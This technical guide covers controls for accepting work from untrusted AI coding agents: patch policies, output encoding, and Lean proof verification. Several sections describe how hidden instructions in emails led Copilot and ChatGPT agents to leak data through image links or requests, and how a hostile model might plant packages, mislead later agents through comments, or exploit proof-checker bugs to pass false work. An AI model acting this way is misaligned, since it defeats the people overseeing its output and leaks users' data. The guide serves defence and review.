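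Git's own `git apply` command let a patch create a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, and then write through the link to overwrite files outside the project folder. Git's developers fixed this in February 2023 with version 2.39.2 and updates to older versions. In April 2023 they fixed a similar flaw in the option that saves the parts of a patch that can't be applied.

The `git am` command, which GitHub uses for this step, reads a patch as an email with the commit message at the top. By design, it treats any line beginning with "diff -" as the start of the changes, so a diff in the commit message can also alter files and mislead a checker. A checker should therefore compare the project's files before and after applying the patch, and not rely on the agent's list of what it changed.

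### An acceptance policy

This policy would suit the date library, which is written in Python:

| What the patch changes | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Location and file type | Accept only Python files under `src/` and `tests/` | A list of permitted places also keeps out dangerous files that nobody thought of |
| Links and permissions | Reject symbolic links, links to other repositories and newly executable files | A link can bring in or overwrite something outside the patch |
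| Binary content | Reject | A reviewer can't read it |
| Size | Accept at most 10 files and 300 changed lines | A person has to read all of it |
| Dependency and lock files | Reject, and let a maintainer add packages separately | Installing a package can run its code |
| Imports | Accept only packages that the project already uses | The code may name a package that no file in the patch adds |
| Build and test set-up | Reject changes to `setup.py`, `pyproject.toml`, `Makefile` and `conftest.py` | Build and test tools load these files automatically |
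| Continuous-integration settings | Reject anything under `.github/` | These settings control automated jobs that may hold secrets |
| Agent instruction files | Reject `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and similar files in any folder | Later agents will follow them |
| Characters | Reject invisible and direction-changing characters, and allow only ASCII in names | The code may look different from what the computer runs |

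A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses. The job should reject a forbidden file, such as `conftest.py`, even if it is in a permitted location, such as `tests/`. If one file breaks a rule, the job should reject the whole patch, since the rest may not work without that file.

A text patch may not be readable, because Git can encode a binary file as text inside it. A patch can also create a link or make a file executable. The job therefore has to check the type of each changed file as well as its name.

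GitHub Agentic Workflows has a similar policy. By default, it refuses patches that touch dependency files, agent instruction files, security settings, common documents such as `README.md`, or any top-level folder whose name starts with a dot. The last rule covers settings folders for editors that don't exist yet. But the published list omits `conftest.py`, `Makefile` and Rust's `Cargo.toml`. The dot rule applies only to folders, so it misses files such as `.pre-commit-config.yaml`, which can name programs to run before each commit.

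Maintainers can close these gaps with an optional list of permitted files. GitHub checks a patch against this list separately from its check for protected files, and the patch must pass both. Permitting everything in a folder therefore doesn't allow changes to a protected file inside it.

A third setting, for excluded files, needs more care. The system strips these files when it generates the patch, before the job with write access receives it, and then exempts them from both checks. An attacker who tampered with the patch after that point could add back an excluded lock file, and neither check would catch it. The job with write access should reject any excluded file that still appears in the patch.

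GitHub's default size limits of 100 files and 1,024 KB allow about 26,000 lines of 40 characters. They stop runaway output, but no maintainer will read that much code carefully.

### Code that runs before anyone has read it

The policy permits new test files, and the test job will run whatever code the agent put in them, possibly before a maintainer has looked at it. That job therefore needs a sandbox without credentials or network access, and it must not write to a cache that a release job will later restore.

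GitHub calls it a "pwn request" when a privileged workflow checks out and runs code from an outsider's pull request. Because of this risk, GitHub treats its own Copilot agent like an outside contributor. By default, automated jobs don't run on Copilot's changes until a person approves them, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains. Since March 2026, a repository's administrators have been able to turn this approval off to get test results sooner. Doing so adds little risk if the project's test jobs have no access to secrets and can't write anywhere important.

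Code from the patch can also run later, during the release build. Some Python projects import their own library while building it, to read its version number. If the date library does this, an ordinary source file from the patch could run in the same job as the publishing credentials. The path rules can't prevent that, because the fix has to change a source file. The maintainers could instead build the package in a job without credentials and pass the finished file to a second job that only publishes it.

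### Dependencies that don't exist

A patch can name a package without including its code. Language models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register an invented name and wait for somebody to install the package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, checked the packages that five models from 2025 and 2026 mentioned in 199,840 answers to programming questions. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of those packages did not exist when the model wrote its answer. The study Churilov repeated, which tested models from 2023 and 2024, found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models has closed at the frontier. The best commercial models have hardly improved, since the lowest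 rate in the earlier study was already 3.6%.

Every model had a higher rate in Python (4.4% to 6.0%) than in JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%). Churilov's test did not cover agents that can look up a package before naming it, and these may well do better.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers don't seem to be doing this on a large scale yet. In about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. If the registered names came up as often as the others, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would have pointed to a newly registered name. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

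Checking that a package exists gives little protection, because installing a nonexistent package fails anyway and a package registered by an attacker passes the check. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that run on a user's own computer, used an automatic classifier to judge 823 package names and flagged 179. About half of those did not exist. The rest existed but had suspicious-looking details. The most common of these was `pil`, which a programmer might install when looking for the image library Pillow. Such a flag doesn't prove that a package is malicious, but it shows that a real name may belong to the wrong project.

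These rates describe unintentional mistakes. A hostile model could deliberately name a package that an accomplice controls, so the policy accepts only packages the project already uses.

### Characters that display differently from how they compile

*Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) shows how an attacker can make the patch a reviewer sees on screen differ from what a compiler or interpreter reads in the file. The Unicode text standard supports Hebrew and Arabic, which run from right to left, so it includes invisible characters that change the direction of display. When an attacker hides these characters in a comment or quoted text, an editor can show the code in a different order from the one the computer follows.

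In one of Boucher and Anderson's Python examples, a function appears to take 50 from an account that holds 100, but it returns before the subtraction, so the balance stays at 100. They produced working examples in all 12 languages they tried, including C, Java, Rust and Python. The websites of GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket all displayed the misleading version in Chrome and Firefox, though the editor vim revealed the hidden characters on two of the three operating systems tested.

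Lookalike letters gave similar results. In ten of the languages, Boucher and Anderson could define two functions whose names looked identical but used different letters, a Latin H in one and a Cyrillic Н in the other. Rust's compiler warned about the mixture. Nearly all the compilers rejected function names containing invisible characters.

Many large compilers, editors and code-hosting sites added defences after Boucher and Anderson reported the problem. *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, the project's summary page, recommends that compilers and build systems raise an error or warning when a direction change in a comment or quoted text has no matching end. That rule allows legitimate uses of right-to-left text. For an agent's patch, it is simpler to ban the control characters that change text direction, and a programmer who needs one can write it as a visible escape code. The date library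 could still include Hebrew month names, because ordinary Hebrew letters need no control characters. The ban would not catch lookalike letters inside quoted text, which could make a comparison fail.

A repository's settings can also change what a reviewer sees, because Git lets a project choose how to display changes to certain files. The review screen for Anthropic's cloud agent ignores these settings and compares the stored contents directly.

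### Comments that a later model will read

Comments don't affect how the date library runs, so a human reviewer may skim them. But the next agent to work on the file will read them. The untrusted model could write in a comment that the maintainers want a certain check removed, and a later agent might believe it. GitHub protects `README.md` and similar documents because agents often read them as background, but it can't protect every source comment without preventing the fix.

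GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes an automatic scan that uses AI to look for malicious patches and leaked secrets before the changes go through. The scanning model reads the comments too, so an attacker can write comments aimed at it. The scan may catch careless attacks, but a clean result shouldn't replace the path rules or the human review.

### A small patch for the leap-day bug

Suppose the agent proposes this change, along with a new test file, `tests/test_leap_day.py`:

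```
--- a/src/dates/parse.py
+++ b/src/dates/parse.py
@@ -1,2 +1,3 @@
 import re
+import some_leap_package
 from dates.tables import DAYS_IN_MONTH
@@ -207,3 +208,3 @@ def check_day(year, month, day):
     limit = DAYS_IN_MONTH[month]
-    if day > limit:
+    if day > limit + some_leap_package.extra_days(year, month):
         raise ValueError("no such date")
```

A minus sign marks a line to remove and a plus sign a line to add. The old code always assumes February has 28 days, so it rejects 29 February even in a leap year.

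The patch is short, applies cleanly, and contains no unusual characters. It changes two ordinary Python text files in permitted folders and no dependency files, so a policy that checked only paths would accept it. The import rule rejects the patch because it imports `some_leap_package`, which the project doesn't use.

Without that rule, the tests would fail with a message that the package is missing. A maintainer might then install it to see whether the fix works, which would run a stranger's code on the maintainer's computer.

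The maintainers start a new run and tell the agent to use only existing packages. This time it imports `calendar`, which comes with Python, and changes the condition to:

```
if day > limit + (month == 2 and calendar.isleap(year)):
```

Python counts a true condition as 1 in a sum, so the limit becomes 29 for February in a leap year and stays the same otherwise. The second patch satisfies every rule. In the test job, the library accepts 29 February 2024 and still rejects 29 February 2023. A maintainer then reads the patch.

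The policy would also have accepted a patch that skipped the check for one date, because that too is a small change to a permitted file. Only the tests or the reviewer could have caught it.

### How current coding agents hand over changes

GitHub, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer coding agents that work in the cloud and return their changes through Git. Their usual arrangements differ in how much the agent, or the service acting for it, can write before a person steps in:

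| Agent | What leaves the environment | What a person normally does next |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | A patch that a separate job turns into a draft pull request | Marks the draft as ready and merges it |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Changes on a separate branch | Approves the automated jobs, then merges |
| OpenAI Codex | A pull request, or a diff for the user's own computer | Merges the pull request or applies the diff |
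| Anthropic Claude Code in the cloud | A branch that the agent pushes | Creates a pull request, then merges it |
| Google Jules | A branch or pull request that the user publishes | Publishes the changes, then merges them |

Copilot has the most explicit approval rule. If a repository requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for the work can't supply one of them, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. The rule has no effect in repositories that don't require approvals, which may include those of many small projects like the date library. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* adds that Copilot doesn't automatically create or merge a pull request when it finishes.

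*Security Best Practices* says that GitHub Actions can't approve or merge pull requests. GitHub has since added optional outputs to Agentic Workflows that approve a waiting job and, experimentally, merge a pull request after it passes certain policy checks. A project that turned on both could merge an agent's patch without anyone reading it.

OpenAI relies more on advice. Its *Codex web* describes the two ways to receive the changes, and its *Agent internet access* tells users to always review the agent's output and work log. By default, Codex has no internet access while it works, but the scripts that prepare its environment have full access. If those scripts install whatever the project's dependency file lists, a merged change to that file could bring in new code at the start of the next task.

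Anthropic's agent pushes its branch before the user reviews the changes. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the agent's machine and sends the agent's requests through a proxy that blocks it from deleting branches or creating tags. The proxy doesn't restrict which branches the agent can update, so the agent could push straight to the main branch unless the repository's rules forbid it. The date library's maintainers would need to protect the main branch before using this agent.

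Users should also wait for the push before they review, because until then Anthropic's review screen shows the agent's own edits but leaves out changes made by commands it ran, such as a code formatter.

Google's agent, Jules, lets users review and approve its plan before it changes any code, according to Google's *Getting started*. The agent may not follow that plan, so approving it isn't the same as approving the patch. The user then publishes the result with a button, according to Google's *Reviewing code changes*. Since August 2025, users have also been able to publish unfinished work at any time (Google, 2025), so a pull request from Jules may contain code that the agent hasn't finished testing.

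Anthropic's optional auto-fix feature lets more than code cross the boundary. The agent watches a pull request, pushes fixes when tests fail or reviewers comment, and may reply to reviewers from the user's GitHub account, with a label marking the reply as the agent's. Anthropic warns that in some repositories a comment can start a privileged job, such as deploying infrastructure. A project that wants to accept only patches should leave auto-fix off.

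## Encoding and sanitising output for the program that consumes it

The date library's agent writes other text besides the patch. Its reply to the stranger appears on a web page, a program may store that reply in a database, and a maintainer may read the agent's log in a terminal. The browser, the database and the terminal can each interpret parts of the text they receive as commands, and each recognises different commands.

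OWASP's improper output handling category covers software that passes a model's output to another component without enough validation or sanitising. OWASP treats relying too much on the output's accuracy as a separate risk. Improper output handling fell from fifth place in OWASP's 2025 list to tenth in August 2026, but its scope grew. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it now explicitly includes terminals and programs that automatically load images or other material mentioned in a reply. The ranking mostly reflects practitioners' opinions, because their vote has three-quarters of the weight and incident data has the rest.

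### The same text in different sinks

Suppose the agent gives an issue this title:

```
Fails on 29/02; see <b>notes
```

In a plain text file, the title does nothing. Other sinks need different treatments:

| Sink | What the raw text can do | Correct treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The browser shows everything after `<b>` in bold, and it would run a script tag in the same place | Encode the text for HTML, so that `<` becomes `&lt;` and displays as an ordinary character |
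| Database query | This title is harmless inside quotation marks, but the apostrophe in a name such as O'Brien would end the value early | Use a parameterised query |
| Shell command | The semicolon ends the command, and the shell tries to run a program called `see` | Start the intended program directly, with a list of arguments |
| Terminal | This title is harmless, but control characters could move the cursor or hide text | Remove control characters |
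| File path | The slash turns "Fails on 29" into the name of a folder | Generate the file name, or resolve the path and check where it leads |
| Web address | The slash can start a new part of the address | Encode the value for an address, and check the destination against an allowlist |

OWASP uses the term "context-aware output encoding" for matching the encoding to the destination. A single web page has several contexts. Between tags, the main danger is `<`, but inside a quoted attribute a quotation mark can end the value. A link's address can also begin with `javascript:`, which makes the browser run code. HTML encoding leaves that prefix unchanged, so the program also has to check the type of address. Markdown, the notation most chat assistants use for formatting, adds another stage because software converts it to HTML. Many converters let raw HTML through unless the developer turns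 that off.

Parameterised queries protect values, but a parameter can't stand for the name of a table or column. The program should choose those names from a fixed list. Parameters also don't help if the model writes the whole query. In one of OWASP's examples, a user asks a chat-based database tool to delete every table, and it does. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises against running model-written SQL directly and recommends strict query builders where possible. A query builder accepts a few choices, such as a table and a date range, and writes the query itself.

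An argument list avoids the shell altogether. To search a file for the issue title, a program could start `grep` with this list:

```
["grep", "-F", "--", title, "bugs.txt"]
```

The title remains one argument, whatever symbols it contains. The `--` stops `grep` from treating a title that begins with a dash as an option. An argument list gives no protection if the program that receives it is a shell.

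Terminals interpret character sequences called ANSI escape codes as instructions to change colours or move the cursor. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* describes how language models can output these codes. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* reported in April 2025 that Claude Code version 0.2.76 did not filter them from the descriptions or output of external tools, so a malicious tool could hide text from the user that the model would still read. A program that prints model output should remove every control character except line feeds and tabs, and add any colours itself.

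Unicode also contains characters that most programs don't display. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work emails and files. An email containing injected instructions led Copilot to put data from the inbox into a link as invisible characters. The user saw an ordinary link, and clicking it sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. A program can remove invisible characters, including the direction-changing ones used in Trojan Source, but it must keep a few of them where Persian, some Indian scripts and many emoji need them.

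For a file path, the program should join the requested name to the permitted folder, follow any `..` steps and symbolic links, and then check that the result is still inside that folder. It has to compare whole folder names, because `/srv/reports-old` starts with the same characters as `/srv/reports`. The agent must not be able to change the folder, or it could replace a file with a symbolic link after the check but before the write. The program can avoid all of this by making up the name itself, for example `issue-412.txt`.

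Addresses need a similar comparison. A program that searches for `dates.example` anywhere in an address would also accept `dates.example.attacker.example`, which belongs to someone else. The program should split the address into its parts and compare the entire host name with the allowlist.

### The order of operations

A sanitiser can include all the right checks and still fail if they run in the wrong order. This order works for most sinks:

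1. Decode the text. A web address can write a slash as `%2F`, so a check that ran before decoding would miss it.
2. Normalise the characters. Unicode has several versions of some symbols, and one common conversion turns the wide `＜` found in Japanese text into an ordinary `<`. If that conversion ran after the check, it could create a tag that nobody had checked.
3. Parse the text completely, and reject it if the parser can't account for every part.
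4. Check each part against an allowlist of permitted elements and values.
5. Rebuild the output from the approved parts, and discard the original text.
6. Encode the result for its sink. This comes last because the right encoding depends on where the text is going.

Later components should not decode the text an extra time, because that could restore a symbol the program had made harmless. Encoding twice is usually safer, but the page then shows `&lt;` instead of `<`.

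Some sanitisers search the original text for bad patterns and delete them, which is weaker than rebuilding the output. For example, deleting `<b>` from `<<b>b>` leaves a new `<b>`. Running the filter repeatedly would solve that case, but the developer would still need to list every dangerous pattern in advance. A program that rebuilds the output can produce only the elements its developer wrote code for, so if it has no code to produce a script tag, it won't produce one, however the tag is written in the input.

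Rebuilding still depends on the parser. An attacker may find a bug in it, or find text that the parser and the browser interpret differently. Limiting the output to a few simple elements makes such differences less likely.

### Transform and verify

Governments had the same problem with files long before language models. A Word document from a stranger may contain a program, or exploit a flaw in the software that opens it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a method called the pattern for safely importing data. The title of its 2018 post, *Import data, not malware*, sums up the method's aim.

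The method first transforms a complex format into a simple one. Everfox, which sells software of this type, describes extracting information from an incoming PDF, discarding the original file and building a new PDF from that information. The transforming software has to read the hostile file, so an attacker may take over that software.

A protocol break then separates that software from the protected network. In Nexor's *Secure Delivery of a Payload*, one machine ends the incoming connection and extracts the content, and another forwards it over a new connection. This stops attacks hidden in the original network messages. Nexor warns that an attacker who breaks into the receiving machine can still alter the content or attack the sending machine. If data only needs to travel one way, a device called a data diode can block the return path.

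Finally, a separate verifier checks the simple format. It can be small because the format is simple, and some suppliers build it into a chip, which is harder to tamper with than ordinary software. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems*, another vendor's summary, says the pattern requires checking both syntax and meaning, and that the destination should block active code such as macros.

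Verification has to come after transformation, so that if an attacker takes over the transforming software, the verifier still limits what that software can send. The GCSB, a New Zealand intelligence agency, requires systems classified Confidential or above to validate all data that passes through a content filter and block whatever fails.

Deep Secure (2020) reports that a UK public body applied the pattern to documents that citizens upload, and describes the results as "100% malware-free". This is a supplier's claim about its own product, and the method cannot fully support it because the program that opens the rebuilt document may have a flaw.

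The date library could apply the same division to the agent's replies. A Markdown parser in a sandbox would reduce each reply to a list of paragraphs, bold words and links. A short program on the trusted side would then check the list and write the HTML.

### EchoLeak

Displaying a reply can trigger a network request, because browsers load images automatically. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025.

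*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts. The attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the instructions. Its reply included an image whose address contained private data. When the chat window tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

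Microsoft had three defences against this, and all of them failed. A classifier didn't recognise the email as a prompt injection. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's reply only if they were written in Markdown's usual notation, and the attack used another valid one. The page's Content Security Policy limited which sites the browser could load material from, but it allowed a Microsoft service that would fetch any address it received, so the service passed the request on to the attacker.

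Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public on 11 June, and said it knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Willison (2025) noted that leaks of the same general type had already occurred in a dozen products.

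Reddy and Gujral recommend limiting replies to a safe subset of Markdown, permitting only approved addresses and tightening the browser policy, but they tested none of these remedies. In their table of expected results, the Markdown restriction fails against automatically loaded images, which is true only if the permitted subset includes images. A parser turns both notations for an image into the same element, so a program that rebuilt the reply without images would have stopped this leak.

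They also suggest a signed image proxy, a server that loads images for the browser, but only from addresses that trusted software has signed. The signature helps only when the model can't choose the address. If the software signs whatever address the model writes, the proxy will deliver the data just as Microsoft's service did.

Displaying output safely gives no protection when the model can make requests itself. In ShadowLeak, a similar flaw from 2025, a hidden instruction in an email led ChatGPT's research agent to visit a web address that contained private data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and company might have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August. As with GitLost, the remedy is to limit the agent's access.

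### Later cases in 2026

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described another leak from Copilot, CVE-2026-42824, which Microsoft rated critical. The victim had to click one link, which led to a genuine Microsoft page. Microsoft sanitised the HTML in Copilot's replies only once each reply was complete. The browser displayed the raw HTML as it arrived, so it requested an image in the reply before the sanitiser ran. The browser policy allowed requests to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which then fetched the attacker's address.

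Varonis recommends sanitising the text when the browser displays it, and reviewing every permitted site that fetches URLs on request. A program can still show a reply gradually by encoding and displaying plain text as it arrives, and holding back each link until it has parsed and checked the whole link.

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, reported three more ways to steal data from Copilot without a click. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the image route went through Bing. Microsoft patched the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

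Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that the researchers concluded "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The image leaks support that view because a permitted Microsoft service relayed the data in all three cases. The code route is a different kind of failure. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed, and no treatment of the displayed text would have fixed that.

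### A Markdown reply, from raw text to safe display

Suppose the date library's agent writes this reply to the stranger:

```
Fixed in **2.4.1**, but years < 1 still fail.
See the [release notes](https://dates.example/notes/2.4.1?ref=7f3a91).

![Build status](https://images.example/status.png?d=7f3a91)
```

The code at the end of each address could be a harmless label or part of a secret. The program that displays the reply can't distinguish the two, so it shouldn't send either.

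The program decodes the reply as standard Unicode text, normalises it and removes any control characters. It then parses the Markdown:

```
paragraph
  text   "Fixed in "
  bold   "2.4.1"
  text   ", but years < 1 still fail. See the "
  link   "release notes"
         host dates.example, path /notes/2.4.1, query ref=7f3a91
  text   "."
paragraph
  image  "Build status"
         host images.example, path /status.png, query d=7f3a91
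```

The project's policy permits paragraphs, bold text and links to its own release notes. The link has the right host, and 2.4.1 is in the program's list of published versions, so the program writes a new address from that list and leaves out the query. It looks up the version because a path can carry data as easily as a query can. The policy doesn't permit images, so the program keeps only the description.

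Encoding comes last. The program writes its own tags and encodes the agent's words, which turns the `<` before the 1 into `&lt;`:

```
<p>Fixed in <strong>2.4.1</strong>, but years &lt; 1 still fail. See the
<a href="https://dates.example/notes/2.4.1">release notes</a>.</p>
<p>[Image removed: Build status]</p>
```

The browser makes no requests when it displays this reply. If the stranger clicks the link, the request reveals only which version's notes they wanted. The page should also have a browser policy that blocks all images in replies, in case the program has a bug. If the maintainers want to show the build status, the program can add an image from a fixed address that the agent doesn't control.

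### Misleading text that displays correctly

This treatment works equally well against a misled model and a hostile one, but it only stops the text from acting as a command. A false statement in the correct form still gets through, as it does with GitHub's filters and typed handoffs.

False output may also be a more common problem than practitioners expect. Invicti reports that voters ranked misinformation near the bottom of OWASP's 2026 list, while it ranked near the top in the incident records. One reason is that models' answers increasingly lead directly to actions, such as filing a report or changing code.

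For the reply to the stranger, the program could confirm from its own list that version 2.4.1 exists, but checking that this version fixes the crash requires running the code.

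## Accepting work on evidence: proofs, tests and reviewers

To find out whether the leap-day patch works, the date library's maintainers can ask for evidence they can check themselves. If they only asked the agent, its answer would be another untrusted output.

The best evidence is hard to produce but easy to check. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them. It doesn't matter whether the pair came from a misled model, a hostile model or a lucky guess, because a wrong pair would fail the multiplication. The recipient has to trust only the program that multiplies, so it helps if that program is small enough for people to examine.

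### What a proof checker accepts

Formal proofs extend this idea to much harder claims. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a comparatively small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from Lean's rules of logic. The software that searches for a proof can be large and unreliable, because the kernel rejects a proof with a faulty step.

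Suppose the maintainers want a proof that the corrected check works for every date. They translate the check into Lean as `checkDay`, define a real date as `RealDate`, and write:

```
theorem check_day_correct (year month day : Nat) :
    checkDay year month day = true ↔ RealDate year month day := sorry
```

The double arrow means the check accepts a date exactly when the date is real. The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which the agent has to supply.

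The maintainers should write this statement themselves. If an agent wrote it, it could use a single arrow, →, which would mean only that every accepted date is real. A check that rejected all dates would satisfy that. Even the right theorem covers only the Lean translation, so the maintainers must also make sure the Python code they release behaves the same way.

Formal statements are easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Somebody would probably notice this mistake because it makes the theorem impossible to prove, but a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous.

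Lean may also accept a proof of something other than the intended theorem. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily assume so. Some statements are also hard to check because they depend on so many definitions. The one for the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of them, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

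The recipient must also decide which axioms the proof may use. An axiom is an assumption that Lean accepts without proof, and a project can declare its own. If the maintainers set no limit, the agent could declare as an axiom that `checkDay` is correct and then "prove" the theorem in one line. Lean has three standard axioms, and Reservoir, Lean's package index, shows how a recipient can permit only those.

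In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tried seven tiny Lean files, all of which built. Five appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposed two of the tricks, and rechecking the proof with the kernel exposed a third. The other three tricks passed every automatic check, including one by a separately written kernel, because they changed what the words or symbols meant, which a person could notice only by reading the definitions.

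### Building in a sandbox and rechecking outside it

A Lean project can contain programs that run while Lean builds it. They normally help to construct proofs, but they can do anything else a program can do, such as deleting files or altering Lean itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category and describes four levels of checking:

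| Check | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the marks that Lean's editor shows beside a finished proof | Catches unfinished steps and honest errors in this theorem | An imported file may contain a placeholder or an extra axiom |
| List the axioms | Catches placeholders and extra axioms in everything the theorem uses | Code in the project may have added a theorem without sending it to the kernel |
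| Run the compiled files through the kernel again | Catches theorems that bypassed the kernel | The project may have damaged the compiled files, changed the meaning of the statement or taken over the machine |
| Use Comparator, with the recipient's own statement | Catches altered statements and keeps malicious code away from the final check | The recipient's statement, the sandbox, Comparator, the kernel or Lean's logic may have a fault |

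Comparator is a tool for recipients who don't trust the submitter. It builds the submitted project in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data, which can't run. Outside the sandbox, it validates the data's format, checks the proof with the kernel and confirms that the theorem matches the recipient's statement. The NCSC's method for importing files similarly puts a small verifier after the complicated and vulnerable step.

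Comparator treats even compiled files as malicious input, according to a participant in a developers' discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026). Lean normally loads such a file directly into memory and uses the addresses inside it without checking them, so a crafted file could corrupt the checker before any checking began.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no readable version because the written ones ran to more than 250,000 pages.

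Nobody could have reviewed that by reading it, but the next day the people who develop Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had chosen it for the occasion.
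2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the submitted theorem matched it.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. They read only the export, so malicious code in the project could not have reached them.

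Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was far quicker than discovering it, which had taken months. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the exported proof filled about 62 gigabytes. One checker, con-leche, accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds using 64 threads, and another, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes using 80.

An older version of con-leche returned no verdict because it didn't support one of the definitions in the proof, which the newer version handled. This outcome was not a rejection, but a recipient's software should never count it as acceptance.

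*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems used only the three standard axioms, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Its theorem statements were identical, so the recipient's file worked for both versions. Rubinstein's run of Comparator on the short version took five hours, and all six kernels accepted it. He ran it without Comparator's sandbox, which the university's machines didn't allow, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs had the same result.

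Alpöge's release also proved a generalised hypothesis about a larger family of functions, and for that proof the submission supplied its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of them, replacing a "less than" sign with "less than or equal to" would include points that make the statement false. Rubinstein's published check explains why the statements have the intended meaning, which the kernels can't establish.

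### When the checker is wrong

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted. The false proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed.

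Using two checkers still helped, since the false proof needed two different bugs. But the checkers have to be up to date and written independently. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the bug in Lean's kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

Bugs outside the kernel matter too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reports a bug in how Lean splits up text, which made a nonsensical proof appear checked. The bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Compiling without errors was therefore weaker evidence of a correct proof than it seemed, and the separate checkers provided the missing assurance.

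Lean's developers now supply checkers that come with proofs of their own correctness. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, which has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Its compiler could still introduce an error, so the developers also wrote a version called con-ron in another language. These checkers can't yet handle the largest proposed projects, which would exceed a billion lines.

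Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under close human supervision. Claude had also helped find the Riemann proof, and both Rubinstein and Sutherland used Claude Code to run their checks. This would have been a serious weakness if the whole verdict had depended on Claude's reports, but Lean's own kernel checked con-leche's proof, a person wrote nanoda separately, and anyone with a large enough computer can download the exported proof and repeat the checks.

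There is little evidence so far that models cheat in this way unprompted. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. The precautions are still worth taking because they require little effort and a hostile model would have good reason to look for such a bug.

### Tests sample behaviour

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do, so maintainers rely on tests. A proof covers every case in its statement, while a test covers only the cases that somebody tried.

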